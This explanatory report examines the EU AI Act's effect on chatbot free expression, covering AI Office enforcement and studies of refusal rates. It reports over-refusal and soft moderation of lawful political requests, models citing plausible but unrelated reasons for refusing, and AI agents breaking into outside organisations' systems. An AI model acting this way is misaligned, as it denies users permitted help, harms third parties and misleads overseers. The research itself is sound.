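This reply answers the Dutch complaint about bias better than the one about unreliability. Newspaper readers often know a paper's politics, but a voter who asks a chatbot which party best matches their views may not notice that it has misstated a party's position. A choice of models helps only if voters compare them. Providers could reduce such errors by checking answers against party programmes and linking to them, without refusing to discuss the election.

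### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained enforcement powers that include evaluating models before release, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and covered safety, security and training, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

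The first known investigations under the Act's rules for these models concern hacking. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers models that are being tested, so the Act does not apply to them.

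Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The remark resembles Breton's talk of shutdowns, but Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, not about anyone's opinions, and the AI Act does give the Commission that power.

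The AI Office also takes advice from a scientific panel of independent experts, most of them academics. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel's advice comes from outside politics, but the Commission still makes the decisions.

None of the enforcement steps reported by early December 2026 concerned lawful speech. Virkkunen said in a speech on 14 October that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Monitoring could affect speech if providers began to scan users' political requests, but she did not mention political content. The AI Office has so far dealt mainly with security, so its record shows little about how it would act during a riot, a war or an election, the kinds of events during which Breton issued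 his warnings.

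## Do the rules lead providers to refuse lawful requests?

Calvet-Bademunt's third objection is that the prospect of a fine could lead providers to refuse more requests, even if the Commission says nothing. A provider that mitigates too little risks a penalty and bad publicity, while one that refuses a lawful request usually risks only annoying a user. He argues that providers will therefore lean towards refusal when in doubt.

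The Commission is unlikely to fine a provider over a single answer, because Article 55 concerns how a provider assesses and mitigates risk overall. The incentive to refuse lawful requests arises when a provider decides how cautious to make a model. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests for posts about immigration would produce illegal incitement, and that the provider can't reliably tell which. A strict filter might refuse 100 requests, including 9 of the 10 illegal ones. The provider could then tell the AI Office that it had stopped 90% of the incitement, and its figures might not include the 91 lawful requests it also refused.

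Calvet-Bademunt cites Daphne Keller, an internet law scholar who has criticised applying compliance models to speech. Compliance of the kind banks practise relies on standard procedures and records that an auditor can check. A provider can easily count the hateful posts its filter stopped, but it has no comparable measure of what the public lost when its model refused to write a lawful argument.

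Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) call safeguards "both natural and necessary", and they name both reputational risk and regulatory scrutiny as causes of excessive ones. A company that feared only bad publicity would refuse many of the same requests, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the AI Act caused it.

### Pressure in the other direction

Refusals also hurt providers, since users can switch to a rival or complain in public. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) recall a 2023 claim that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Critics took this as proof of left-wing bias. xAI later presented its chatbot Grok as "anti-woke".

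Several providers now treat unnecessary refusals as a fault to fix. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Google worked on reducing refusals of harmless requests, and OpenAI introduced a training method for GPT-5 meant to replace many outright refusals with safe, partial answers. These are the companies' own accounts, but they show that providers see a commercial reason to refuse less.

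An article in Ripon Forum argues that regular public rankings of models could strengthen this competition. It cites as a precedent the ranking of American universities by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group where Mchangama is a senior fellow. The top score in that ranking rose from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026.

Competition probably protects popular speech better than unpopular speech. A chatbot that refused to discuss immigration would lose many users, but one that refused to write for a small, disliked movement would lose few. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in 2025, even though its model refused more of the researchers' political prompts that year than any other Western model they tested. A firm that buys a model for coding or customer service has little reason to care whether the model will write a Facebook post about colonialism.

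### What chatbots refused in 2024 and 2025

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt first tested chatbots' answers in their February 2024 study of six systems. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to an extract in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The chatbots also tended to write for one side of an argument but not the other, though the evidence was anecdotal. For example, they would not write Facebook posts against transgender women's participation in women's sport. In April 2025 the two researchers and Anzabi published an update, *One Year Later*, reporting that some models had become more open.

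Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test between 26 August and 10 September 2025, sending the same 64 prompts to each of eight models. In 24 of the prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The topics included the origin of COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, reparations for racism in the United States, and whether Marine Le Pen's exclusion from the French presidential election threatened democracy. The researchers left out anything illegal. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments.

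The refusal rates below follow from the acceptance rates they published:

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | All prompts, same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
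| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 21% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% | – |

Together the models refused about 17% of the prompts. The six American and French models refused no requests for arguments, only requests for Facebook posts. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues suggest that companies are more sensitive about what looks like advocacy. That would fit the incentive argument, since a post is ready to publish and a company might expect more blame for it than for a summary of other people's views. The user can still learn the arguments from the chatbot but has to write the post without its help.

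The researchers chose the prompts by consensus, without systematically sampling news or public debate. They submitted each prompt once, in English, and looked only at the first reply. They used programming interfaces instead of ordinary chat, though a manual check of 12 prompts per model found no significant difference between the two. With so few prompts, small gaps mean little, such as the difference of three refusals between Google's and Meta's results for Facebook posts.

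The comparison with 2024 is even less exact, because the researchers had added prompts since then. The falls for Anthropic and Google are large enough to suggest a real change, but the new prompts might account for OpenAI's smaller one.

### Answers that take the opposite side

A chatbot can also restrict speech through soft moderation, which means answering but arguing against the request. Hard moderation is an outright refusal. Greene and Shapiro, two Princeton researchers who wrote a companion chapter for the October 2025 report, looked for both. They used AI models to turn news headlines into opinion questions, then asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side. Another model, GPT-4o, classified which side each text took.

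They found no hard moderation and little soft moderation in the direct answers, but the posts were less reliable. When they asked for a post answering no, both models wrote one answering yes 22% of the time. When they asked for a post answering yes, OpenAI's model wrote one answering no 11% of the time, and DeepSeek's did so 13% of the time. OpenAI's model restricted posts that argued against free-speech principles, and DeepSeek's restricted posts that accused China of destabilising the Middle East. Some of the switches may be mistakes by the model or by GPT-4o rather than moderation.

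Soft moderation would be a convenient response to the AI Act, because a provider could avoid producing text it worries about and still report a low refusal rate. A falling refusal rate might therefore hide a shift from refusals to soft moderation. The 2025 test of eight models partly accounts for this, since the researchers counted contradictory answers as refusals.

### What the tests can show about the AI Act

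Refusals fell between February 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, and September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for new general-purpose models began. If the prospect of regulation alone made models more restrictive, refusals should have risen over that period.

The Commission could not yet impose fines when the researchers ran these tests, and actual fines may have a stronger effect than the prospect of them. Models already on the market, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, also did not have to comply yet. Refusals might have fallen further without the Act, but no study compares models with and without the duties. In the same period, companies also revised their training methods, and the Trump administration began its campaign against "woke AI", which gave American providers a political reason to refuse less. A more direct test would compare a model's responses to the same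 prompts before and after its provider adopted measures for the AI Act, with everything else about the model unchanged.

Differences between providers are easier to interpret, because the same EU rules apply to all of them. In the 2025 test, the model from France's Mistral AI refused 5% of prompts and Anthropic's refused 27%. In 2026, SpeechMap, an open research project that asks models to write contentious texts, found a similar contrast in about 569,000 responses from 269 models. Mistral AI came first among the companies and Anthropic 20th.

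The same model can give very different results depending on its mode. In SpeechMap's test, xAI's Grok 4.20 fulfilled 98.2% of requests in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, but only 62.6% without it. SpeechMap suggests that the company may have tuned the model's behaviour in one mode and neglected the other, which would have nothing to do with any law. The project uses an AI model to judge the responses. Such judges often disagree about individual answers, but the overall share of fulfilled requests barely changed when SpeechMap replaced its judge.

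Companies' own choices therefore seem to explain most of the variation so far. The law could still raise every provider's refusals by a similar amount, which a comparison between providers would not show.

The EU's second place in the think tank's 2025 ranking of jurisdictions also doesn't show whether the rules lead providers to refuse lawful requests. The ranking is based on laws and public policies, not on what chatbots refuse. It covers many subjects, including defamation, copyright and AI literacy, so a jurisdiction can rank high overall even if one of its laws discourages lawful speech.

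Calvet-Bademunt's EU chapter for the 2026 edition similarly finds a "mixed picture", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Calvet-Bademunt on AI and Free Expression in the EU* (2026). Calvet-Bademunt credits the AI Act's restrictions on facial recognition with protecting expression, but warns that open-ended provisions about disinformation and "abstract harms to society" invite misguided enforcement and self-censorship. This warning is about what vague law encourages and does not measure what providers have done.

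### Can one government's rules reach users elsewhere?

In his October 2026 article, Calvet-Bademunt argued that companies' worldwide policies can extend one government's restrictions to people in other countries. He cited a survey in which about one in five American voters had asked a chatbot about elections and politics.

Whether a restriction spreads beyond Europe depends on how the company applies it. A chatbot company could filter answers by location, much as social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. If the company trains the model itself to refuse, the model will refuse wherever it is used, including in products that other firms build on it. Separate European and global versions would cost more to train and test, so measures adopted for the AI Act would plausibly reach users outside Europe.

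In the 2025 test, only Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models refused requests for arguments, and every refusal concerned a subject that is sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or Taiwan. The researchers had asked in English and reached Alibaba's model through Google's cloud service, so the restrictions evidently still applied when the models were used outside China. This shows that a country's rules can affect chatbots used elsewhere, but it does not show that the EU's rules have done so, because China directly controls what chatbots may say about politics, whereas the AI Act lets providers choose their own measures.

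The Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that reviews the company's content decisions, published a broader study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, in July 2026. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from six providers to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world, and sent all the requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict political speech and 14% of those about places that don't. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) lists Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey among the restrictive places, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States among the permissive ones.

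The averages combine models that behaved very differently. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, because a model can give a plausible reason unrelated to the actual cause.

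The study does not test EU law. The Board grouped places by their restrictions on political speech, not by how they regulate AI, and none of the countries that ABC News names is in the EU. More importantly, the same models handled both sets of requests, so any duties the AI Act imposed on their providers were the same whether a flyer attacked Donald Trump or Xi Jinping. The Act therefore cannot easily explain the 20-percentage-point gap. It might have contributed to the 14% refusal rate for requests about permissive places, but the Board had no comparison that could show this.

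The findings support part of Calvet-Bademunt's claim, since users in a free country encountered limits that resemble another country's laws. But company policy may not be the reason, and even an excellent policy on free speech might not prevent the problem. The Board could not determine the cause and listed both biases in training data and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. ABC News also describes research published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers linked such differences to government influence over the text available in a language, but found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots.

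### Clearer usage policies

Calvet-Bademunt's remedy is for companies to align their usage policies, the published rules on what users may ask a model to produce, with international human rights law. He made this case in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, which deals with restrictions on disinformation and misinformation. The paper takes its standard from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with a three-part test similar to the European one. The treaty does not bind companies, but Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, has argued that companies with policies grounded in such standards can better resist governments that want legitimate speech removed.

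Calvet-Bademunt offers criteria that machine-learning teams can check when they draft and enforce a policy. In the October 2025 report, he and his colleagues had already put questions of this kind to providers' rules:

- Does the policy define disinformation, and does it name the harm that justifies the restriction?
- Does the restriction serve an aim that the treaty recognises, such as public health or the rights of others?
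- Has the provider considered ways to prevent the harm without restricting speech, chosen the least intrusive one, and checked that it works?

A user might ask a chatbot for a post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. If the provider bans "misinformation" without further explanation, the user cannot tell whether the request is allowed. A provider that followed the criteria would have to explain what harm the post might do, and why it could not write the post and add reliable information about the evidence. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that a chatbot may answer a factual question about the virus's origin with the best information available, but they object to an unexplained refusal when the user wants help arguing a case.

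In 2025, seven of the eight companies had rules on disinformation, while the eighth, xAI, only told users not to mislead people. Four of the seven gave at least a rough definition of disinformation, and none named the harm behind all of its restrictions. The position paper examined eight leading providers' policies as they stood on 21 January 2026 and found much the same faults: vague prohibitions, poorly specified harms and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives.

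A provider that gives clear reasons for its policies could show the AI Office why it permits a lawful request as well as why it refuses a dangerous one, which could weaken the incentive to refuse too much. Better policies may not change how models respond, though. In the 2025 report, Mistral AI scored 4 out of 16 for its terms and policies and its model refused 5% of prompts, while Anthropic scored 7 and its model refused 27%. To change the responses users get, a provider would also have to apply the criteria in training and measure how often the finished model refuses requests that its policy allows.
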